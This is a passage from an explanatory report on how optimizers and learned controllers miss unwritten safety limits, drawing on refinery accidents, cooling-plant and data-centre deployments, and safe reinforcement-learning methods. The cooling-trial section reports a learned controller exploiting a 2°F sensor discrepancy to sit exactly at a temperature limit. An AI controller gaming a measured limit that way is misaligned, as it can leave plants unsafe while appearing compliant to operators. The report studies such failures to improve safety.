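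Ice formed on the outside of a heat exchanger, and the cold made the steel brittle. When the staff restarted the pump, oil about 150°C hotter than the metal rushed in, according to AIChE (2007), and the steel fractured. The explosion and fires killed two workers, injured eight and disrupted gas supplies for nearly three weeks.

The missing limit was that the flow of hot oil may restart only if the exchanger's metal is above a minimum temperature. Separate limits on the oil's flow and temperature would not express this, because the danger depended on how cold the exchanger was when the oil arrived. An optimizer set up to restore gas sales would have restarted the flow as soon as a pump was available, which is essentially what the staff did.

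Metallurgists have long known that cold can make steel brittle, but the people running the plant did not know what that meant for this exchanger. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the supervisors and higher management also lacked the knowledge to deal with a pump shutdown, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's summary, *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, quotes the Commission's criticism that the operating procedures never mentioned the importance of the oil flow.

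The operators did not know about this limit, so neither interviews nor records of their past behaviour could have revealed it. A hazard study, which systematically examines what might go wrong, had a better chance. Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) reports that the parent company's investigators thought a detailed hazard study might have identified the danger. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) lists the lack of such a study among the plant's failings, along with performance problems that went unchallenged after Esso centralized its engineering support.

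### Richmond: a limit that specialists knew

At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, a pipe carrying hot oil from a crude distillation column ruptured on August 6, 2012. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention, according to the CSB (2015). Sulfur compounds had thinned the pipe's carbon steel through sulfidation corrosion, which speeds up as the oil gets hotter or contains more sulfur.

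The CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) found that the percentage of sulfur in the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85 percent between 1984 and 2012. Chevron stayed within its written design limit for total sulfur in the blend throughout that period. The oil in this line also became hotter, from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002. In 1991, the refinery had shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, without reviewing how this would affect corrosion.

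The section that failed lost about 33 percent of its wall thickness in its first 26 years, or 1.3 percent a year. Over the next ten years it lost another 57 percent near the rupture, or 5.7 percent a year. The metal left in 2002 would have lasted about 53 years at the earlier average rate, but only about 12 at the later one. The change in crude was only part of the cause, because steel with little silicon corrodes faster and this section corroded much faster than its neighbours.

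The missing constraint was a combined limit on sulfur and temperature for this steel. Chevron's specialists knew a good deal about it. One inspector wrote that carbon steel in this service had an upper limit of 550°F, while the pipe was running at about 650°F. Over ten years, a small group of employees made at least six recommendations for more inspection or better steel, but managers did not implement them for this section of pipe. Planners rejected a replacement before the 2011 maintenance shutdown based on thickness measurements from pipe bends, which are less prone to this corrosion than straight sections.

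Buying crude suits an optimizer because crude can account for up to 90 percent of a refinery's operating costs, and crudes with undesirable properties, such as high sulfur, are often cheaper. An optimizer with a limit on total sulfur but no model of the pipe wall would have bought the cheaper crudes until it reached the sulfur limit or another written constraint. It could have made the kind of change in one planning cycle that Chevron made over 28 years. The 550°F limit was written down, but in a maintenance recommendation that someone building such an optimizer might never read.

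### Texas City: when the unwritten practice is unsafe

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, shows why engineers should not copy everything experienced operators do. During a startup, operators pumped liquid into a distillation tower for three hours without removing any. The liquid overflowed through the relief system and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

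The written procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower to 50 percent on the level gauge, or about 6.5 feet. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) examined 19 startups over five years, including the last. In 15 of them, the liquid rose beyond the gauge's range, which ended about 9 feet up the 170-foot tower. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total, and the low-level alarm for slightly more than five hours.

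Operators kept the level high, and often controlled it by hand, because it swung widely during startups and losing the tower's liquid could seriously damage the furnace that heated it. Their actions suggest that they did not know overfilling the tower was also dangerous. BP's managers had little excuse for that gap in knowledge, since another tower in the same unit had overfilled in 1994 and released a large amount of flammable vapour.

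BP's list of safe operating limits contained no maximum level for this tower. An optimizer built from that list could have kept adding feed to shorten the startup. Adding a limit of "level below 100 percent" would not have fixed the problem, because the gauge could not read above 100 percent however full the tower was. Shortly before the explosion, the faulty gauge showed 78 percent and falling when the liquid was 158 feet high.

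Learning from the operators could have made the model worse. Suppose an engineer inferred from the records that the level must stay above 9 feet during a startup. This constraint would be false, because the procedure called for 6.5 feet. If another engineer then added a correct upper limit of, say, 8 feet, no level would satisfy both, and somebody would have to decide which limit to relax. In two of the 18 earlier startups, the pressure had risen above the relief valves' settings and nobody had investigated, but the 18 startups would still appear to support the operators' habit because none had ended in disaster.

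If asked why they kept the level high, operators would have given a true answer about the furnace. Discovering that the practice was unsafe also required asking what a high level could do. Following the written procedure instead would not have fully solved the problem. The CSB found that the procedure was out of date and lacked instructions for handling the swings in level, so operators had to improvise. The accident also had other causes. The instruments were faulty, the shifts had communicated badly about where the liquid should go, and the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days.

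The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) criticizes decisions at Richmond that encouraged people to keep the unit running despite hazardous leaks, and notes that employees were reluctant to use their authority to stop work. A controller trained to imitate such a crew could learn to keep a leaking unit running.

### What the law requires companies to write down

US law already required the limits that were missing at Torrance and Texas City. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard, a company must document safe upper and lower limits for its process and the consequences of going outside them. It must also write operating procedures for every phase of operation, including temporary operations, that state these limits and consequences and the steps to avoid or correct a deviation.

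The law therefore covers abnormal modes, but companies can still overlook them. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering Safe Park and for returning to normal operation, but none for running the unit in between. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, proposed a $7,200 penalty for the missing procedure. Its proposed penalties for the accident totaled $566,600 across 19 citations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Cites ExxonMobil Refining & Supply After Torrance Explosion* (2015).

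A written limit can also be out of date. BP's list gave the Texas City tower a maximum pressure of 70 psi, although the company had lowered the allowable maximum to 40 psi in 2003. An optimizer that used the list could have raised the pressure enough to open the relief valves and still shown the pressure as within limits.

A duty to document limits doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize the hazard behind them. Neither the state nor Chevron required a dedicated review of corrosion and other forms of damage at Richmond. The CSB found that hazard analysis teams there identified such damage only if a member happened to know about it. After the fire, the CSB urged Chevron to carry out these reviews, and in 2017 it accepted the company's response. California's 2016 draft rules for refineries would have required companies to conduct these reviews and to involve operators and maintenance workers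 in hazard analyses as early as possible.

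## What happened when optimizers were deployed in working plants

Optimizers have run in working plants for decades, so their history shows how people discover missing limits during ordinary operation. Model predictive control (MPC) has the longest record.

### Why operators switch MPC off

At most sites, operators have the final say on whether an MPC controller runs. Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, gives about a dozen reasons they switch one off. One is that a key constraint is missing, either because nobody included it at the start or because a variable that used to be harmless has since become a limit. Many of the other reasons are unrelated to missing constraints. An operator may have missed the training, the model may no longer match the plant, or the crew may prefer to run the unit by hand.

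Boder once examined an optimizer that coordinated several controllers on a refinery's catalytic cracker and its distillation columns, and that had been off for quite a while. The operators had gradually clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures it could move, and many of the variables it had to keep within limits, until it had no freedom left to optimize. Boder has seen this problem more often than any other with such controllers, and recommends training and discipline so that operators resist clamping.

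But an operator may also clamp a variable to make up for a missing limit. In the column example, where the optimizer lacks the flooding limit F + 3S ≤ 150, an operator who sees the column flood could clamp the feed at 90. Like the 90-unit pump, this clamp prevents flooding only until the feed becomes harder to separate. The column would then flood again, and the operator might clamp the steam as well. Each clamp is reasonable at the time, but the reason for it isn't recorded, and the optimizer can no longer move either of its variables freely.

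Perry (2019), a control engineer at Chevron Phillips Chemical, takes this second view of clamps in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*. Perry writes that when operators clamp a variable to prevent poor control, the usual cause is a design fault or a wrong or missing part of the model. The two readings call for different repairs. Engineers should remove a clamp that is a bad habit, but removing one that replaces a missing limit brings the hazard back.

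One clamp can also lead to another. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues use a two-variable example to show that one clamped limit can reverse the direction in which the optimizer moves a flow. It might start cutting the feed or using more steam. An operator who doesn't connect this change with the earlier clamp has a reason to add another.

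Some companies prevent clamping by locking most limits, so that operators can do little more than turn the controller on or off. According to Boder, few sites do this. One advantage is that operators who dislike what the controller does have to switch it off, which forces engineers to deal with the problem. The drawback is that operators lose a quick way to add a limit that the engineers forgot.

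Boder's account is one practitioner's experience, and survey data give only a partial picture of other plants. Oil & Gas Journal cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were running 86 percent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which the figure was 77 percent. Both figures are about two decades old. Neither measures how often controllers were clamped, because a controller that has no room to adjust anything still counts as running.

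Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* reports a 2009 survey covering 305 MPC applications. The most common general problems were low robustness to model errors (26 percent) and difficult tuning (23 percent). "Inability to cope with specific objective" accounted for 15 percent. Of the answers about how the theory should improve, 16 percent concerned building know-how into the controller, and another 16 percent concerned unsteady operation such as startups and shutdowns. Unwritten limits are common in both areas, but the survey had no category for missing constraints.

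Operators may switch a controller off for reasons other than a missing limit, so the number of switch-offs doesn't show how many limits are missing. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator may turn MPC off whenever its moves are hard to understand, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. Some of those moves are correct. For example, when one steam valve on a paper machine reaches its limit, the controller may let one moisture reading drift off target to bring another closer. This can look like a mistake to someone used to single-loop control.

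### The cooling trials of DeepMind, Google and Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits of one learned controller in much more detail. It reports on trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One was a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

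Both plants made cold water for air conditioning. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, took heat out of the water, and cooling towers released that heat outdoors. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running, to use as little energy as possible.

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site, and it kept to the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller.

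This is a better comparison than most plants can offer, but the trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, and the savings were smaller at high temperatures and loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

The controller had 59 constraints on its actions, such as the allowed range of a chiller's temperature setting, and 24 on sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. It could guarantee the first group but had to predict the second. At each step, it worked as follows:

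1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 action constraints.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained readings would reach. The networks learned from recorded plant data (offline reinforcement learning) and retrained every day.
3. It discarded every combination that the networks expected to break a limit.
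4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 percent of the time, it tried one that looked promising but uncertain.
5. If no combination survived, it handed the plant back to the rule-based controller.

For an upper limit u, a combination a passed the third step only if

μ(a) + ασ(a) ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 44.9 and the combination passes. If it is 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the controller discards it. The rule therefore creates a back-off that grows when the networks disagree.

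This protection covers only the listed limits. Each network had 25 outputs, one for energy and one for each of the 24 constrained readings. If the managers had forgotten a 25th reading, the networks would not have predicted it and the filter could not have rejected an action because of it. The deliberate experiments in the fourth step would not have accounted for it either.

### What the facility managers could not list

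Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a situation violated a constraint, but had great difficulty listing every constraint beforehand. They had never needed to express their limits so precisely. Some limits were also complicated. One maximum temperature was set by a nested formula that combined up to six measurements and values chosen by the manager.

The list of constraints that the managers, Trane and the researchers drew up was at times too strict or contradictory. In some control steps, the filter left no actions to choose from. The researchers traced this to conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. They also regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the rule-based one. Several times, the list had blocked an action that the learned controller would otherwise have chosen and that the rule-based controller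 had taken, so the team relaxed the constraints. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them.

The learned controller could not follow some limits even when they were listed, because it did not plan far enough ahead. To prevent wear, the chillers were not supposed to turn on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers. The chillers' running time also had to be balanced over several weeks. The controller could not plan for this, so the researchers did not let it choose the order in which chillers started and stopped.

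The researchers also knew that small violations of the limits on sensor readings were acceptable, but they found it very hard to get people to give specific penalty values. Without those values, they could not turn the limits into soft constraints in the usual way.

Whether a limit is met also depends on the sensor that measures it. A sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher than the main sensor for the same water. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would show 45°F, exactly the limit. This saves energy if the main sensor is right, but if it reads 2°F too low, the water is too warm and the controller is exploiting the error.

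Trane's operators had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. The plant automatically returned to rule-based control if the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Trane or the researchers could also disable the learned controller whenever they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations. Disabling it by hand can prevent the plant from violating a limit nobody has listed, as long as someone is watching and recognizes the danger.

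### Google's data-centre controller

The trials built on a system that Google had already used to cool its own data centres. In 2016, this software only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this took too much effort, so Google let the software act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards, including continuous monitoring, the removal of low-confidence actions, and fixed rules as a backup. Operators could take back control at any time.

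The software checked each action against a list of safety constraints that the data-centre operators had defined, and the local control system then checked it against its own list. The second list can make up for an error or omission in the first, but not for a limit that nobody thought of, because that limit is missing from both.

As a precaution, Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. This gave some protection against such limits, because a plant that stays near familiar conditions is less likely to reach a limit that nobody has discovered. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would gradually remove this protection.

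Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with past performance is weaker evidence than a comparison of alternating days. It is unclear whether the controller used reinforcement learning. The economics survey does not count it as a confirmed case, but Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to theirs.

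### More recent deployments

The learned controller on ENEOS Materials' butadiene column is one of the longest-running in a chemical plant. Before it took control, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand, according to Control Global. The controller then ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Over the following year, the column used about 40 percent less steam than under manual control. These accounts come from ENEOS Materials and its supplier Yokogawa, which did not list the controller's limits in them or report whether the six-month review uncovered any missing ones.

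ENEOS (2024), a separate company in the same group, announced that an AI system had been running a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves at once. Limits on combinations of variables matter more with that many valves, but ENEOS doesn't explain in the announcement how it found them.

Since 2021, Meta has used reinforcement learning to set the airflow in some of its data centres, while the permitted ranges of temperature and humidity stay fixed. At a pilot site, this cut supply fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. The policy controls only airflow, so it has few ways to break a limit that operators never wrote down, but too little air could still cause a local hot spot that doesn't show up in the average temperature.

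Microsoft's optimizer recommends where to place new racks of servers, within limits on space, power and cooling. A missed limit is hard to correct because a rack stays where workers install it. Baxi, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers*, write that the problem involves complex considerations that are hard to elicit in a single model. They therefore introduced the software in phases and worked with data-centre managers to add practical considerations along the way. They estimate that the software reduced the share of wasted power capacity by 1 to 3 percentage points.

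*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The network includes two engines that produce both heat and electricity. Their manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours, which allows some shorter runs, but the controller's designers prohibited every run shorter than three hours. They also let the controller choose only from a few settings taken from the old rules. The network ran stably, but the controller performed much worse than in simulation. Lademann and colleagues note that restricting a controller's choices can exclude the best solution, though their results do not show how much of the gap came from these restrictions.

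| Deployment | Source of the limits | Changes after start-up | What people can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling trials (Luo and colleagues) | Facility managers, Trane and the researchers | Relaxed strict or conflicting limits | Trane or the researchers could disable the controller |
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Data-centre operators | Planned to widen the operating range | Operators can take control back at any time |
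| Butadiene column (Yokogawa) | Rule-based limits of unstated origin | Revised the policy, using plant data and staff feedback | Operators can stop the policy |
| Crude oil unit (ENEOS) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Airflow (Meta) | Fixed temperature and humidity ranges | Not stated | Not stated |
| Server racks (Baxi and colleagues) | Researchers and data-centre managers | Added practical considerations in phases | Managers can decline a recommendation |
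| Factory heating (Lademann and colleagues) | Temperature limits, the manufacturer's specification and the old control rules | Not stated | Old rules take over automatically outside the temperature limits |

According to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, the German chemical company Evonik plans to proceed in similar stages, starting with systems that only observe and advise, then letting them act within defined safety boundaries. During the advisory stage, operators can object to a recommendation before it reaches the plant. But they only see recommendations for situations that arise during that stage, so six months without a shutdown would not test the limits that apply during a restart.

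Another common precaution is to restrict the optimizer to a narrow range around current settings. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), a study of cement kilns that does not report a live deployment, lets its optimizer change each setting by at most 5 percent. It also holds the raw material fixed and prevents total fuel use from rising.

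Such a range gives less protection than it seems to when a limit involves several variables. It protects against unknown limits only if it is narrow enough and its centre stays in place. On the column, the operators' usual settings are F = 90 and S = 19. Within 5 percent of those settings, the most profitable choice is F = 94.5 and S = 18.9, which puts F + 3S at 151.2 and floods the column. A 3 percent range would stop the optimizer at 148.3. But if engineers then centred a new 3 percent range on the optimizer's settings, the next run would reach 152.8 and flood the column.

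### Why strict limits are noticed before missing ones

In the cooling trials, limits that were too tight showed up immediately, because the new controller ran out of actions or the old one did something the new one was not allowed to do. Luo and colleagues describe no comparable check for missing limits. A missing limit gives the optimizer more actions to choose from and raises the predicted savings, so nothing prompts an engineer to investigate.

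Engineers could also use this comparison between controllers to find missing limits, by looking at the actions that only the new controller takes. In the trials, for example, it made the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did, which used more energy in the cooling towers but less overall. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it probably was, but chillers generally need this water to stay above a minimum temperature. If the list had lacked that minimum, the first signs of trouble would have looked like the same improvement.

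Operators' surprise alone is a poor test of whether a setting is harmful. In Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is*, a worker with 20 years' experience tried bottle-making settings that contradicted everything they believed about the process, and the bottle met its specifications. At ENEOS Materials, the unfamiliar valve movements that worried operators also proved harmless. But a good bottle or a steady column only rules out damage that appears quickly.

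The two errors also affect different people. A limit that is too tight reduces the savings, which the project's engineers and managers are already measuring. A missing limit may first make an operator uneasy, and when the operator responds by adding a clamp or switching the optimizer off, this appears in the records as poor use of the optimizer. The published deployments contain more examples of overly tight limits than of missing ones, but missing limits could be just as common, since they are harder to see.

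Operators will quickly notice a missing flooding limit if the column floods within the hour, but a limit that is too tight can last for decades if nobody tries anything else. At a Mitsubishi Chemical plant, operators had run an ethylene column at constant pressure for more than 20 years. According to Kano and Ogawa, MPC then lowered the pressure, which improved the separation, and raised the feed until the column reached its flooding limit. One skilled operator was "speechless with surprise" at how much money the old practice had lost. The controller could make these changes safely because its designers had included the flooding limit.

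People notice strict limits sooner, so most early corrections are likely to make the list less strict. When two constraints conflict, engineers also have to decide which one is necessary, and they may relax the one whose purpose nobody remembers. The list can then lose a limit that the plant needs, even if it started out too cautious.

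## What safe reinforcement learning protects and what it misses

Safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a control policy while keeping specified quantities below set limits. A policy is a rule that picks an action, such as a steam flow, from the plant's current state. Most of these methods need somebody to name the quantities first. A few related methods instead keep the optimizer close to how people ran the plant in the past, which can keep the plant within a limit that nobody named.

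### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ κᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Here sₜ is the plant's state at step t, aₜ is the action, and r is the reward, usually profit or energy saved. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count less. Each cᵢ is a quantity to limit, κᵢ is its bound, and E is the average over all the ways disturbances might occur. For the distillation column, c₁ could be 1 for every minute in which the pressure difference exceeds 30 millibar and 0 otherwise. The bound κ₁ then caps the average discounted number of such minutes.

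If nobody defines a constraint on flooding, the training problem doesn't distinguish a policy that floods the column from one that doesn't. The exception is when flooding also harms something that was specified, such as product purity, and the training simulator reproduces that effect.

Bloor and colleagues distinguish safety during training, while the policy is still trying things out, from safety after deployment. They also distinguish limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. Process plants usually need limits to hold at every step in both phases, but the standard methods mainly keep a trained policy within limits on average.

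### What the main methods guarantee

Lagrangian methods turn each constraint into a price. The algorithm maximizes

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − κᵢ)

where J(π) is the expected reward of policy π and Cᵢ(π) is its expected cost of type i. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current prices λᵢ, then raises the price of any cost that exceeds its bound and lowers the price of any cost that is comfortably within it. These prices are Lagrange multipliers, like the 5.75 for the flooding limit in the column example, and an unnamed cost again has a price of zero. A simpler variant uses fixed penalties that an engineer chooses by hand. Bloor and colleagues warn that good values are hard to find and that the policy may still break the limits.

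A Lagrangian method that succeeds keeps each named cost within its bound on average, which can be a weak guarantee. If the bound allows an average of ten minutes a day above a temperature limit, a policy that exceeds the limit for ten minutes every day complies, but so does one that stays below it for 99 days and exceeds it for nearly 17 hours on the hundredth. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) notes that a policy can satisfy a constraint on average and still be very likely to violate it.

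Chance constraints replace the average with a probability, for example that the plant stays within its limits in at least 95 percent of runs. To achieve this, *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) trains the policy against a tightened limit:

gⱼ(xₜ) + bⱼ ≤ 0

Here bⱼ is the back-off. Engineers can simulate the policy many times and look for the smallest bⱼ at which the share of runs that stay within the real limit reaches the target.

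Meeting several limits at once takes more margin than meeting one. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses Boole's inequality, by which the chance of breaking at least one limit is no greater than the sum of the chances of breaking each. With five limits and a total allowance of 5 percent, each limit gets 1 percent. If the variation is normally distributed, that requires a back-off of about 2.3 standard deviations. The same method uses Cantelli's inequality, which assumes no particular distribution and requires almost ten. Even this cautious calculation covers only the listed limits, so a plant could satisfy all five with 95 percent probability and still break an unlisted sixth every day.

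Safety filters check each action before it reaches the plant. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that works with any learning algorithm, or even with a human operator. At each step, it uses a model of the plant to look for the action closest to the proposed one from which the plant can stay within its constraints:

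minimize ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖ subject to the predicted states staying within every listed limit

If the proposed action is acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest acceptable action. The plant then stays within the listed limits at every step if the model is exact, or with a probability that the engineers choose if the model is statistical. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism for a plant that is already outside its limits, where the basic filter may find no acceptable action.

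Suppose a learned policy for the column proposes a feed of 100 and steam of 20. A filter with only the original three limits lets the proposal through, even if its model predicts the flooding correctly. With the flooding limit added, the smallest correction that satisfies all four limits is a feed of 93.75 and steam of 18.75.

### DEPLOY-RL and its deployment contract

A company with a trained policy also has to decide whether to switch it on. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this decision and evaluates it on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables, 12 manipulated variables and 21 kinds of disturbance.

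The test first scores how a policy copes with a given set of difficulties, such as noisy sensors, delayed valves or slow drift:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk describes the worst 5 percent of outcomes, and recovery time is a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The test then has three stages:

1. It runs simulations mainly in conditions where the score is close to 0.8, uncertain, and likely to matter in practice. This took 152 simulated runs per policy, against 185 to 320 for the other search methods.
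2. A neural network uses the results to predict the policy's probability of failure. The test adds a safety margin to this prediction, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies.
3. If the prediction plus the margin is at most 5 percent, the test approves the policy. If the prediction alone is above 5 percent, it rejects the policy. In between, it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

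Of the policies the test approved, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative in the main comparison. The test reached a decision on 88.6 percent of policies and abstained on the rest. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to decide on the same 85 percent of policies, the gap narrowed to 4.8 percent for the test against 7.2 percent for its closest rival. Removing the option to abstain raised the share of wrong approvals to 16.4 percent.

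The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits policies that are both approved and unsafe to at most 10 percent of all the policies tested. If the test approved only half of them, up to a fifth of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on what Jang and colleagues call a deployment contract, which specifies the mix of conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure, the significance level behind the 10 percent bound, and the controller that takes over when the test abstains. In their experiments, 70 percent of conditions were normal and 30 percent stressful. When the real mix differed from the contract by 10 percent, wrong approvals rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. At a 30 percent difference, they reached 19.4 percent, but regular recalibration lowered that to 9.2 percent.

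Recalibration helps when the plant encounters conditions that the contract underestimated, but not when the score leaves out a hazard, because the recalibrated test uses the same score to decide which policies are safe. On the paper machine, the safety constraints covered the paper's weight and moisture. A policy that met both while overheating a bearing would score as well as one that kept the bearing cool.

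The score can hide violations of even a named limit. A policy that breaks a limit 20 percent of the time, with a tail risk of 0.2 and a recovery time of 0.1, scores 0.82 and passes. The company would have to decide whether that is acceptable for that limit, because the score gives a sheet of paper with the wrong moisture content the same weight as a dangerous temperature if the violation rate includes both.

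### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on records of past operation. It suits plants where trial and error would be dangerous, but it has a characteristic fault. The algorithm learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Many versions train this function towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

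where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers every possible next action a′. Many of those actions never appear in the records, so the estimates for them are guesses. The maximum picks out the guesses that are too high, and the policy learns to chase rewards that don't exist.

To reduce estimation errors, researchers have designed algorithms that avoid unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, which Bloor and colleagues describe, lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the records. Implicit Q-learning evaluates only actions that the records contain. If operators always kept the column away from flooding, the settings that flood it are unfamiliar, so an algorithm that avoids them also respects the flooding limit, even without a penalty for flooding.

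Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, make this penalty explicit. Their controller picks the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) − λ₁ × unfamiliarity − λ₂ × (change from the last action)²

To measure unfamiliarity, Durkin and colleagues train a neural network to compress each recorded combination of state and action into four numbers and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar combinations less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the penalty. On a simulated start-up of a polymerization reactor, the controller tracked the target product concentration with an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.222 for the controllers that had generated the data and 0.242 for implicit Q-learning. The researchers attribute implicit Q-learning's larger error to its staying so close to the recorded data that it missed better actions that were slightly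 unfamiliar.

A penalty of this kind is a soft limit, so enough profit will overcome it. Suppose the column's optimizer has no flooding limit but pays a penalty for leaving the operators' usual settings:

maximize 10F − 4S − λ[(F − 90)² + (S − 19)²]

With λ = 2, the optimizer chooses a feed F of about 92.4 and steam S of about 18.5. That puts F + 3S at about 148, just below the flooding limit of 150. If all prices double, the same penalty lets the feed rise to about 94.6, F + 3S reaches about 151, and the column floods. An engineer who didn't know about the limit would have no reason to adjust λ when prices changed.

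Another approach corrects the policy's actions while it is running. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) targets the unsafe actions that a policy may choose where its training data are thin. It trains a second neural network to estimate the cost of each action, and the network's structure makes that cost a bowl-shaped function of the action. The correction can then follow the slope down from a doubtful action to one with a lower estimated cost. A hazard that adds nothing to the estimated cost would not affect the slope, so this method, like a safety filter, depends on named costs.

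### Keeping the optimizer within the region of past data

An engineer can prohibit unfamiliar settings instead of penalizing them, commonly by limiting each variable to the range between its lowest and highest past values. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, point out that industrial data rarely fill the whole box these ranges define.

A separate range for each variable can allow dangerous combinations that operators never used. If the column's operators always cut the steam when they raised the feed, an optimizer limited only by these ranges could still raise both and flood the column.

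A tighter region is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, its outline is the one a rubber band would form around the data. Staying inside it never violates an unnamed limit if every recorded point satisfies that limit and any mixture of two permitted settings is also permitted. The flooding limit meets the second condition because if F + 3S is at most 147 at two settings, it is at most 147 at every mixture of them.

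Other limits leave a gap in the middle of the operating range. For example, a compressor may vibrate badly between 3,000 and 3,400 revolutions per minute, so operators run it either slower or faster. The convex hull of their settings includes the dangerous band. A one-class classifier, which learns the shape of the data from recorded points alone, can exclude it.

Schweidtmann and colleagues compared the two methods on eight artificial data sets with two variables each. For each one, they trained a neural network to predict a known function and then looked for the point with the lowest prediction. The figures show how wrong the network was at the point it recommended:

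| Shape of the data | Error within the convex hull | Error within the classifier's region |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two separate circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The proposed procedure tests the data for holes and separate clusters, using the classifier if there are any and the convex hull otherwise. But the test can't detect a shape that merely curves inwards, such as the banana, so the procedure would choose the convex hull for the data set on which the hull did worst.

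Real data can have such gaps too. Schweidtmann and colleagues found several gaps and a separate cluster in the data for their model's 20 inputs, which came from about 10,000 records of a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. The records don't show why the gaps are there. Operators may have avoided those conditions because something goes wrong in them, or the unit may never have needed to run in them.

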